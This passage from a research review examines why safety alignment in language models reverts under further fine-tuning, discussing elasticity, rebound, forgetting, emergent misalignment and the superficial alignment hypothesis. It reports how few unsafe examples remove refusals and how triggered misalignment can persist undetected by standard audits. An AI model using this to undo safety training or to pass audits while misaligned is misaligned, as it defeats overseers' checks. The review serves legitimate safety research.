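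### How far the models moved, and how much data brought them back

Ji and colleagues addressed this last problem by measuring KL divergence between the fine-tuned models and the base model. They recorded how far safety training had moved each model, then trained it on unsafe data until the divergence dropped below 0.01 and counted the unsafe examples this took. The percentages in the table are the unsafe examples as a share of the safe ones.

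| Safe examples | Llama2-7B: KL after safety training | Llama2-7B: unsafe examples to return | Gemma-2B: KL after safety training | Gemma-2B: unsafe examples to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 961 (96%) | 0.18 | 923 (92%) |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 844 (42%) | 0.21 | 853 (43%) |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 801 (16%) | 0.24 | 709 (14%) |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 729 (7%) | 0.25 | 598 (6%) |

The paper's most direct evidence for rebound is that both models were further from the base model after 10,000 safe examples than after 1,000, yet needed fewer unsafe examples to return. Llama2-7B needed 24% fewer and Gemma-2B 35% fewer. For both models, the number needed fell with each increase in safety training. The drop was larger relative to the distance covered. Llama2-7B needed about 4,600 unsafe examples per unit of KL divergence after the smallest amount of safety training and about 2,700 after the largest.

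The model's divergence from the base model fell almost to zero, which also counts somewhat against the familiarity explanation. A model that had merely learned the BeaverTails style from 10,000 examples might switch quickly to unsafe answers in the same style, but I would expect that style to keep it different from the base model. The result is especially surprising because the unsafe examples come from the same dataset and should reinforce the style. I would want to see it repeated before relying on it much.

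The same table fits the formal definition of elasticity less well, which requires inverse alignment to use a *far smaller* dataset than alignment did. After 1,000 safe examples, Llama2-7B needed 961 unsafe ones. After 2,000, both models still needed more than two fifths as many. Only the results for the two larger safety datasets come close to meeting the definition, and how close depends on what "far smaller" means. Ji and colleagues say that only a small amount of unsafe data is needed in each case, which is true in absolute terms but not relative to the smaller safety datasets.

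Most of the improvement in the ratio also comes from its denominator. The first 1,000 safe examples moved Llama2-7B a distance of 0.21, and the next 9,000 added only 0.06. If additional safe examples change the model so little, it isn't surprising that undoing 10,000 of them takes far fewer than 10,000 unsafe ones. The ratio of 729 to 10,000 therefore doesn't show that each unsafe example is almost fourteen times as powerful as each safe one. Ordinary diminishing returns don't explain, however, why the number of unsafe examples needed went down.

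A model could also cross the 0.01 threshold without any pull towards pretraining. In the made-up example, a KL divergence below 0.01 bits from the pretraining text means that the model refuses between about 16% and 25% of the time. An attacker who trains the aligned model to answer everything will take its refusal rate from 90% towards zero, passing through that range on the way. The model would then count as having returned, even though it was being trained to stop refusing altogether. To test whether the model settles near its pretraining behaviour or only passes through it, one would continue the unsafe training past the threshold and see if the divergence rises again. If it rose as fast as it had fallen, there would be no sign of a pull towards pretraining.

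The alignment datasets are small compared with those of developers, who may use millions of examples. If the number of unsafe examples needed kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in safe examples, Llama2-7B would need roughly 265 after a million safe examples. Four points between 1,000 and 10,000 can't support such a long extrapolation, but the estimate suggests what to look for in a larger replication, which could start with the models and code that Ji and colleagues have made public.

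### Other training methods and the reversed experiment

Most of the rebound results use SFT, but developers usually use preference optimisation as well. Ji and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm most associated with RLHF, and with DPO, KTO and SimPO. KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad, and SimPO is a simplified version of DPO that needs no reference model. They report the same pattern for all four, with models given more positive training tending to do better at first and worse after negative training. According to Peking University's project page, the phenomenon does not depend on the algorithm.

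That is useful evidence against the idea that rebound is a quirk of SFT. But the experiments still share the same problems, because changing the algorithm leaves the opposed pairs of examples in place. Another arXiv version describes DPO runs in which the first stage was still SFT on positive reviews. Only the reversal used DPO, with negative reviews as the preferred responses and positive ones as the rejected responses. Such training pushes directly against what the model has just learned, so it closely resembles a deliberate attack but not ordinary customisation.

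The reverse experiment trained models on negative IMDb reviews first, then on positive reviews, which undid the effect. Models with more negative training scored worse at first but better after the positive training. This pattern again grew stronger with model size, across versions of Alibaba's Qwen model with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters.

The reversed run shows that rebound does not happen because good behaviour is unnatural for a model. Unwanted behaviour that comes from fine-tuning seems to be just as easy to remove as good behaviour. This fits the finding by Guo and colleagues that a few safety examples can restore refusal after harmless fine-tuning has damaged it. Developers may therefore be able to quickly repair a model that someone has trained to misbehave.

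But the result makes the role of pretraining harder to isolate. The model became negative in the original run and positive in the reversed run, matching the data that came last each time, as one would expect if the most recent training has the most influence. Recency explains the general pattern of rapid reversal without assuming any pull towards the base model. It isn't a complete alternative to rebound, though, because it doesn't explain why more training in one direction should speed up the change in the other.

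The two explanations make different predictions about data that push in neither direction. Suppose a model has learned to write favourable reviews and is then trained on mathematics problems. If models tend to return to their pretraining distribution under any further training, the reviews should drift back towards the base model's mixture of sentiments, but if only recent, relevant examples matter, the reviews should change very little. The rebound experiments always use opposing data, so they support a claim about what happens when a model is trained to do the opposite, but not the paper's broader claim that aligned models tend to revert upon further fine-tuning.

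### Larger models and more pretraining

If rebound grows with model size and pretraining data, as Ji and colleagues report, then increasing either one to make models more capable also makes the problem worse.

The model-size experiments compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on IMDb and BeaverTails. Larger models' scores fell faster at the start of negative training and more slowly afterwards. The same trend appeared on IMDb with DPO. Another arXiv version adds an IMDb run with Qwen1.5 72B, which also showed elasticity. This shows that the effect doesn't disappear at ten times the size, but one additional model is weak evidence about whether it continues to grow.

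Larger models generally learn more from a given number of examples, which would produce the same curves. A 7-billion-parameter model may become negative faster than a 0.5-billion-parameter one because it learns better from negative reviews. The presentation of the results makes this difficult to rule out. Each curve in the size comparison combines the four amounts of positive training, with a shaded band for the spread, so it shows how fast models of each size respond to negative data on average. The distinctive claim of rebound is that *more positive training* speeds up the response. Showing that this effect gets stronger with size requires comparing the four amounts separately within each model.

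The experiment on the amount of pretraining data used TinyLlama, a small open model whose developers released checkpoints from different points in its pretraining. These checkpoints have the same architecture and number of parameters. Across the checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, more pretraining made the initial decline faster and the later decline slower. Checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens followed the same trend.

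The effect almost vanished at 0.1 trillion tokens, where negative training hardly changed how positive the model's output was. At 0.5 trillion tokens it was clearly visible. Ji and colleagues infer that a threshold lies between the two, but say they lack the checkpoints to locate it.

The relative sizes of the datasets do not easily explain a threshold there. Even if each of 10,000 positive examples were 1,000 tokens long, they would total 10 million tokens, and 0.1 trillion is 10,000 times as much. The pretraining data are already far larger than the alignment data, which is the situation that the theorem describes. A more natural explanation is that a model with so little pretraining cannot yet learn much from 2,000 examples. In that case, the later trend might also reflect a growing ability to learn from fine-tuning data, whether positive or negative.

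The theorem doesn't directly predict these trends anyway. In the version that uses three separate datasets, let $|\mathcal{D}_1|$, $|\mathcal{D}_2|$ and $|\mathcal{D}_3|$ be the sizes of the pretraining, alignment and perturbation data, where the perturbation data are the small dataset used for further fine-tuning. The compression rate on a dataset is its length after compression with the model's probabilities, divided by its original length, so a lower rate means better prediction. The theorem says that, as the perturbation data grow, the compression rate on the alignment data changes about $k = |\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$ times as fast as the rate on the pretraining data. This is a statement about the ratio of two speeds. The proof also gives the speed for the alignment data on its own, which for large $k$ is roughly proportional to $1/k$:

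$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} \propto \frac{1}{k}, \quad l = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\gamma_2}{d|\mathcal{D}_3|} \propto \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_1|}.$$

Here $\gamma_2$ is the normalised compression rate on the alignment data. The size of the alignment data cancels out, so each additional perturbation example does the same damage after 1,000 safe examples as after 10,000. More pretraining reduces the damage per example because the theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all the data mixed together, and one more example matters less in a larger mixture.

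In the experiments, more alignment training and more pretraining both made the decline faster. The experiments measured sentiment and safety scores, which need not change in step with compression rates, so the results do not refute the theorem. But neither trend follows from the theorem, so calling the experiments a confirmation goes too far. Explaining the reported reversal in the order of the models, and the falling number of unsafe examples in the KL measurements, requires accounting for how training changes a network.

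## Explanations from how fine-tuning changes a model

The theorem of Ji and colleagues treats a model as if it had trained on all its data in one mixture, so the order of the data makes no difference. In practice, models train in stages, and each stage starts from the weights left by the previous one. Other researchers have tried to use this sequence to explain the loss of alignment, by working out what a training step does to a model in a given state. Most of their explanations do not require a pull towards the pretraining text.

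*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation, deriving an equation for how fast a model gains or loses alignment during supervised fine-tuning.

### The alignment score and its two forces

Huang and colleagues divide all pairs of prompt and response into an aligned set $\mathcal{A}$ and the rest. In experiments, a judge model makes the division. The *alignment score* is the probability that the model gives an aligned response to a randomly drawn prompt:

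$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y:\,(x,y)\in\mathcal{A}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

If refusing counts as aligned, the made-up model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests has a score of 0.9.

The derivation is easiest to follow when a response is a single token. The model computes a number for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $\pi$. If the training data contain the tokens in proportions $p$, one step of SFT with step size $\eta$ changes the logits by approximately

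$$\Delta z = \eta K (p - \pi).$$

The matrix $K$, called the kernel, describes how much a change aimed at one token also affects others. In the general version, it also describes how much a change aimed at one prompt affects other prompts. The step raises tokens that are more common in the data than in the model's output and lowers those that are less common.

The model's probabilities can also be split by outcome. Let $\tilde\pi^+$ be the distribution of its aligned responses and $\tilde\pi^-$ the distribution of the others, so that $\pi = S\tilde\pi^+ + (1-S)\tilde\pi^-$. Combining the two equations gives the change in the score:

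$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top K p}_{\text{driving force}} \;\underbrace{-\,(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top K \pi}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big].$$

The driving force depends on the training data and is positive when the data resemble the model's aligned responses more than its other responses. The rebound force depends on the model's current output. For longer responses, the equation sums over all positions and weights each by the probability of the text before it. The equation assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, so it applies to SFT on limited data and not to pretraining.

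In the simplest case $K$ is the identity matrix, which means that nothing spills over. The rebound force then becomes

$$-S\sum_i (\tilde\pi^+_i)^2 + (1-S)\sum_i (\tilde\pi^-_i)^2.$$

Each sum of squares measures how narrow a distribution is. It equals 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it uses ten wordings equally often.

Suppose a model answers dangerous requests in ten equally likely ways, and someone trains it on those ten answers with a step size of 0.1. The table shows how the first training step changes models with different refusals.

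| Refusal rate | Wordings of the refusal | Rebound force | Driving force | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | One | −0.89 | −0.10 | −0.89 points |
| 90% | Ten | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.16 points |
| 99% | One | −0.99 | −0.10 | −0.11 points |

The first two models refuse equally often and train on the same data, but the one that always words its refusal the same way loses its refusals 5.5 times as fast. A training step pushes each token down in proportion to its current probability, so one refusal with a probability of 90% is pushed down ten times as hard as each of ten refusals with a probability of 9%. The same effect works in reverse for a model that gives one particular bad answer 90% of the time and otherwise refuses in ten ways, which has a rebound force of +0.89.

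Huang and colleagues conclude that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned states are both more reversible, but the last row complicates this. The force, which is the speed at which the *log-odds* of refusing change, is largest for the model that refuses 99% of the time. Yet that model's refusal rate falls most slowly in percentage points, because the factor $S(1-S)$ is tiny there. A very well-aligned model can therefore keep a high refusal rate for longer at first.

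The name "rebound force" is also a little misleading, because the pretraining distribution does not appear in the equation. If the training data match what the model already produces ($p = \pi$), the two forces cancel and the model does not change, however far it is from its pretrained state. Acting alone, the rebound force would lower the refusal rate from 90% to 9% in the model with one wording, and to 50% in the model with ten. The base model in the running example refuses 20% of the time, so the force would not return either model to its pretrained refusal rate.

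Unlike the elasticity theorem, the equation shows how additional alignment training could make a model refuse less often after an attack. Suppose longer training makes refusals both more frequent and more uniform. For example, a longer-trained model might refuse 90% of the time, always in the same wording, while a model with less training refuses 70% of the time, in ten different wordings. If both then train on the ten answers, the first model's refusal rate falls below the second's after about 19 steps, when both are roughly 64%. This could produce the reversal in the models' order that Ji and colleagues reported, if their longer-trained models did have narrower outputs.

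### Reversing three base models

The two forces are too complex to measure in a large model, so Huang and colleagues tested whether models behave as the equation predicts. They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, which they first trained briefly on Alpaca so that the models could follow instructions. They left Qwen3-8B out of the safety tests because its base checkpoint already showed signs of safety training. Each stage used 8,192 examples, and each result is an average over three random seeds.

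For safety, the first stage used safe answers to BeaverTails questions and the second used unsafe ones. The second task began with bad behavior instead. Its first stage taught bad advice to produce *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Its second stage taught good advice. The third task used IMDb film reviews, with the two stages in both orders.

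The second stage quickly brought the score back to its starting level in every task, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Misaligned models returned to normal as easily as aligned models lost their alignment, and a few training steps on good advice removed most of the misbehaviour.

These results show quick reversal in newer models too. They also weaken one rival explanation, that a model learns unsafe answers quickly because it already knows the dataset's style. The safe answers came from Qwen3-8B and the unsafe ones from BeaverTails, so the two sets had different authors even though they answered the same kind of question. But a quick return after any amount of alignment training is a weaker finding than Ji and colleagues' report that more alignment training made the return faster.

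Huang and colleagues next tested the role of narrowness by preparing four sets of safe responses to the same harmful requests. The narrowest set repeated one refusal sentence, and the second used ten stock refusals. The third contained responses written by Qwen3-8B, and the fourth contained those responses rewritten in ten styles, from playful to technical. The researchers trained Llama and Gemma on one of the sets and then on either unsafe answers or Alpaca.

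Models with narrower training data reached lower safety rates in the first stage. In the second stage, they lost safety faster than the other models from the same safety rate, with either kind of reversal data. This result distinguishes this account from elasticity, because the elasticity theorem depends only on dataset size, and these four datasets had the same number of examples. The datasets differed in more than variety, though, since a stock refusal is much shorter than a written one. The comparison between one stock sentence and ten isolates variety best, because little else changes.

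A further problem with the Alpaca runs is that Alpaca is not neutral data. Huang and colleagues chose it as unrelated to safety, which should make the driving force small and leave mainly the rebound force. In the runs by Cao and colleagues, however, Alpaca consistently weakened refusal, while mathematics problems mostly did not. Huang and colleagues' models had also trained on Alpaca before the first stage, so the second stage took them back to familiar data. Mathematics problems would make a better test.

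The kernel $K$ may help explain why those two datasets differ so much. Both forces act through $K$, which tends to be larger when the training prompts resemble the prompts in the safety test. General instructions resemble harmful requests more than word problems do, so training on general instructions should change refusal more. Researchers could test this conjecture by measuring the kernel in a small model.

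### The trace that earlier training leaves

Huang and colleagues then added a third stage, which repeated the data of the first. It started from checkpoints where the second stage had returned the score to within half a percentage point of its original level for safety and sentiment, and within three points for misalignment. Models with a longer first stage learned faster in the third, for safety, misalignment and film-review sentiment in both directions. Huang and colleagues call this the *rehearsal priming effect*.

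Two models can have the same score and still differ in this way because the score measures how often a model refuses but not the wording it uses. Suppose two models each refuse 20% of dangerous requests. The first has never had alignment training and refuses in ten equally likely ways. The second has learned to refuse and then unlearned it, and its remaining refusals always use the sentence from its training. If both train on that sentence, with a step size of 0.1 and the identity kernel as before, one step raises the first model's refusal rate by 0.26 percentage points and the second's by 1.4.

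Huang and colleagues looked for such a trace by measuring how well Gemma-2-2B predicted its first-stage data at the checkpoints with matched scores. The table gives the log-probability per token, averaged over the three seeds. Numbers closer to zero mean better prediction.

| First-stage data | Base model | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable film reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
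| Unfavourable film reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Safe answers (BeaverTails) | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Misaligned advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal of its behaviour, the model still assigned the tokens of the safe answers a geometric mean probability about 40% higher than the base model did. The values for reviews and safe answers rise with every increase in the length of the first stage in all three seeds, but those for misaligned advice are noisier.

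A pull towards pretraining does not by itself explain why the models still predict the first-stage data better than the base model does, or why the length of the first stage matters. If the second stage had returned the models to their pretraining distribution, neither effect would remain. Huang and colleagues consider their results compatible with elasticity, since a model may move towards its pretraining distribution without reaching it. Elasticity would still need a second mechanism to explain why how far the model remains from that distribution depends on its training history.

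Part of the trace may simply reflect familiarity with similar data. The base model in the first column had no second stage, while all the others had just trained on closely related data. A model may get better at predicting favourable reviews because it has read many unfavourable ones. For favourable reviews, the change from the base model to the 128-step model accounts for 0.108 of the total gain of 0.127. A control model trained only on the second stage would show how much of this comes from familiarity with film reviews. The further rise from 128 to 1,024 steps is better evidence of a trace, and it is much larger for safe answers (0.104) than for reviews (about 0.02).

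Ji and colleagues continued their reversal until the KL divergence from the base model fell below 0.01, whereas Huang and colleagues stopped when the model's behaviour matched. The results are therefore compatible, and they show that a safety score can return to its old value while the model's predictions remain measurably different.

This matters for safety audits because somebody could misalign a model and then repair it until it passed the same behavioural tests as an untouched model. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a few steps of training on bad advice made such a model misbehave again.

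### Forgetting, and losing access

Faster relearning, which psychologists call savings, is an old finding. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks show it too. In some experiments from the 1980s and 1990s, training on unrelated associations even restored forgotten ones.

Research on savings is part of a larger literature on *catastrophic forgetting*, the severe damage that training on new data can do to what a network learned before. The simplest explanation of fragile alignment is that a network can forget its safety training like anything else it has learned. Training on each new dataset changes weights that earlier abilities depend on, and nothing in the new data preserves those abilities.

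Ordinary forgetting, unlike elasticity, does not move a model toward any particular state. Fine-tuning an aligned model on data unrelated to pretraining or safety training should move it away from what it learned in both, so its KL divergence from the base model should grow or change in no consistent direction. Under elasticity, the divergence should shrink.

The closest test of this supports elasticity. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions. Each run used 3,000 instructions, selected either at random, for having the largest gradients (the ones that would change the weights most), or for having middling gradients. They then measured how far each fine-tuned model was from its pretrained and aligned versions, and how often harmful requests succeeded.

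| Model | Examples | KL from pretrained | KL from aligned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

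In both models, the examples that moved the model furthest from its aligned state also left it closest to its pretrained state. Undirected forgetting gives no reason to expect that pattern.

However, the comparison only ranks the fine-tuned models against each other. To know how far any of them had returned toward the pretrained model, we would also need the divergence between the aligned and pretrained models. Style may also account for part of the effect. Bach and colleagues found that the large gradients came mostly from tasks with short answers, unlike the long answers an aligned model usually gives. Learning to answer briefly may make a model look more like its pretrained version without undoing much else.

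They also checked whether the large gradients pointed from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. In the final layers, large gradients pointed that way slightly more than medium-sized ones did. For one group of attention weights in Qwen, the cosine similarity with the direction back to the pretrained weights was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium-sized ones, where 1 means an exact match and 0 means no relation. There was no difference in the middle layers. These results are only weak evidence of a pull towards the pretrained weights.

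Another possibility is that the model forgets much less than it seems to. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that fine-tuning can change which abilities a model uses without removing any of them. Palit and colleagues summarise the 2024 evidence as showing that a different prompt can bring back capabilities that fine-tuning appeared to remove. On this reweighting view, a model that no longer refuses still has the ability to refuse but gives it too little weight.

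The reweighting view can be tested without further training. If a fine-tuned model and a base model that refuse equally rarely both receive a prompt that encourages refusal, this view predicts that the fine-tuned model will refuse more often, because it has an ability that the base model never acquired. If fine-tuning had fully returned the model to its pretraining distribution, the two would respond alike.

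Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, show how quickly an apparent loss of safety can reverse. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten refusals of harmful requests, and the score rose back to about 99%. Both rounds of training made ten passes over their ten examples.

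The experiment lacks a comparison with a model that never had safety training, so it cannot show whether the original safety training persisted. If ten refusals could also make a base model refuse 99% of the time, the quick recovery would show only that refusal is easy to learn. The priming experiments of Huang and colleagues come closer to the right comparison because they vary the amount of earlier training and match the starting scores.

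Zheng and colleagues have stronger evidence from an artificial task in which they controlled what the model knew. They taught a small model facts about 100,000 fictional people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To see what remained, they retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this after the training on new people had ended, the model answered about 96% correctly. The retraining could not have taught it those answers, so the facts must have survived in the weights.

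In a similar task, Palit and colleagues found that a model can partly recover lost facts without retraining on them. They trained a model on two groups of fictional people, whose attributes came from separate sets of possible answers, and then only on new people whose attributes all came from the second set. During this second stage, recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined.

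They propose that the early steps shift all the model's internal representations in the same direction, towards the set that contains the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another but become unreadable. Once the model has to tell the new people apart, this shared shift interferes, so training reverses it. The lasting loss of old facts comes from changes specific to individual facts, which accumulate more slowly.

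A pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, also recovered the old facts when the new facts were arbitrary. When the new facts concerned real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer, the model never recovered the old facts during training. Yet deleting the largest single component from each weight update restored most of them, while deleting a random component of the same size had no effect.

As in elasticity, the model moves back towards its earlier behaviour under further training, but whether this happens depends on what the new facts have in common, not on the size of the earlier dataset. The experiments concern factual recall, however, and refusal may work differently. Researchers could apply the same deletion to a model that harmless fine-tuning has made less safe, to see how much of the lost safety behaviour is still in the model but inaccessible.

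### Realigning models with emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a useful test because the model behaved well before the fine-tuning that misaligned it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) started with a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, which the paper counts as 120 samples, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.1%, from a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

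The repair was less complete on other measures. In a wider set of tests, all kinds of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another domain may mainly suppress the broad misbehaviour, while data from the same domain does more to reverse the original training.

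Their explanation for the quick changes in both directions is that bad advice makes malicious characters from pretraining more active, and that good advice on any subject can make them less active again. This would explain why health advice helped a model that had learned to write insecure code. The explanation resembles the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues.

A pull towards *pretraining* does not obviously predict this result, because GPT-4o was a fully post-trained assistant before it learned to write insecure code, and the repair made it behave like that assistant again. One could broaden elasticity to say that a model returns to whatever larger body of data shaped it. This version fits, since OpenAI's post-training presumably used many more than 6,000 examples, but it is a claim about small and large datasets in general and gives pretraining no special role.

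The two explanations predict different results if training continues. Under the persona account, the repaired model should settle near the assistant it used to be. If pretraining has the stronger influence, the model should move past that point towards the base model. Testing this requires access to the base model, so an open model would be a good choice.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether realignment is so easy. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

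The abstract concludes that rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled. The experiments mostly support a narrower conclusion, that the apparent *immunity* to further misalignment came from the difference in length. The return of misalignment after a repair fits the priming effect well. Still, the length artefact is a warning for all experiments of this kind, because a model that has changed its style of answer may look as though it has changed its values.

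### Fine-tuned behaviour that persists

Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that unwanted behaviour added by fine-tuning and tied to a trigger in the prompt could survive later safety training. This would not be expected if models tended to revert under any further training. More recent work on emergent misalignment suggests that such behaviour persists to varying degrees.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After the full 10,000 examples, the model gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time on the standard test questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the insecure-code examples, the rate was 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o under the same prompt. The remaining misaligned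 answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

The 0.41% figure is small, and most of the misalignment had clearly gone. The more worrying result is that a standard test can miss what remains. Dubiński and colleagues found a much larger gap between the standard test and the coding prompt when they mixed the two kinds of data instead of using them in sequence. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers under the standard test, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned under the coding prompt.

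The gap between 22.3% and 0.41% also suggests that the order of training matters a lot. The original insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so the model trained in sequence saw a larger share of insecure code than the one trained on the mixture, yet it ended up far less misaligned. The training settings differed somewhat, but a theory that treats all of a model's data as one mixture gives no reason to expect this gap in misalignment.

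Huang and colleagues' equation suggests why a behaviour tied to a trigger might survive later training. Harmless conversations have little in common with prompts that contain the trigger, so the kernel between them should be small, and both forces should be weak on those prompts. A behaviour should then last longer the less its trigger resembles the later training data. If elasticity instead acts on the model as a whole, behaviour tied to an unusual trigger should fade along with everything else that fine-tuning added.

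## Explanations from where alignment sits in a model

Other explanations start from how little alignment training seems to change in a model. If the change is small, a little more training might be enough to undo it. Researchers have looked for the change in the style of the model's answers, in their first few words, in a direction of the model's internal activity, and in a few per cent of its weights.

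### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment only teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text contains many ways of responding to a question, and on this view alignment selects the way a helpful assistant would respond.

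If so, a small dataset should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference optimisation. Crowd workers compared its answers with other models' answers to the same 300 prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. It also did better than the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

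This is good evidence about what people like in an answer, but it includes very little about safety. Only 13 of the training examples showed the model declining a request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* also supports the hypothesis. Base models and their aligned versions make nearly the same token choices at most positions, and they differ mostly in stylistic words. But *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) calls the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. A handful of examples were enough to teach Llama and Mistral models the style, but their performance on mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept improving with more examples.

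Part of this dispute is about what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean, so later work tried to define the superficial part of alignment. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined it as whatever a model can learn by changing only its last layer, which turns the internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained only this layer of the Llama 2 base models to imitate the chat versions.

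| Llama 2 model | Unsafe answers | Correct maths answers | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B base, new last layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 80% | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B base, new last layer | 0% | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 0% | 32.4% | 71% |

The new layer reproduced all of the safety gain on these questions but only part of the gain in mathematics, so safety looks like the most superficial part of alignment. But learning good style does not by itself make a model safer. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7B base model on the LIMA examples, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 66% to 84%.

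Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that there is no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to the last layer. They measure information instead. Given a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches this level using the model:

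$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or new weights, all of which count toward its length. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the base model Olmo3-32B on school mathematics from below 30% to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Including the target $\delta$ in the definition also answers the 2024 criticism, since a short program can be enough to do a task well even when doing it as well as possible takes a long one.

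The experiments cover mathematics, translation and following instructions, so they leave open how much training safety requires. It is also disputed whether post-training creates reasoning ability or brings out what the model already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes strong reasoning after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples as a sign that the ability was already in the pretrained weights. In experiments with a small OLMo model, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) finds that minimal supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning. But *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against assuming that SFT only brings out old abilities and that reinforcement learning creates new ones, since each method can do either, depending on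 the training signal and on whether the model could already produce the behaviour.

Task complexity could give a precise meaning to "algorithmically simple" in the definition of elasticity, which describes an aligned model's return to its base behaviour. It would be the length of the shortest program that makes an aligned model behave like its base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the opposite direction, from the base model to the desired behaviour, and a short program in one direction does not guarantee a short program in the other. If rebound is real, the program that restores the base behaviour should get shorter as alignment training gets longer.

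### Only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues gave the best-known version of the argument as it applies to safety in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, but the numbers here are from the 2024 preprint. Qi also led the 2023 study that found fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken safety.

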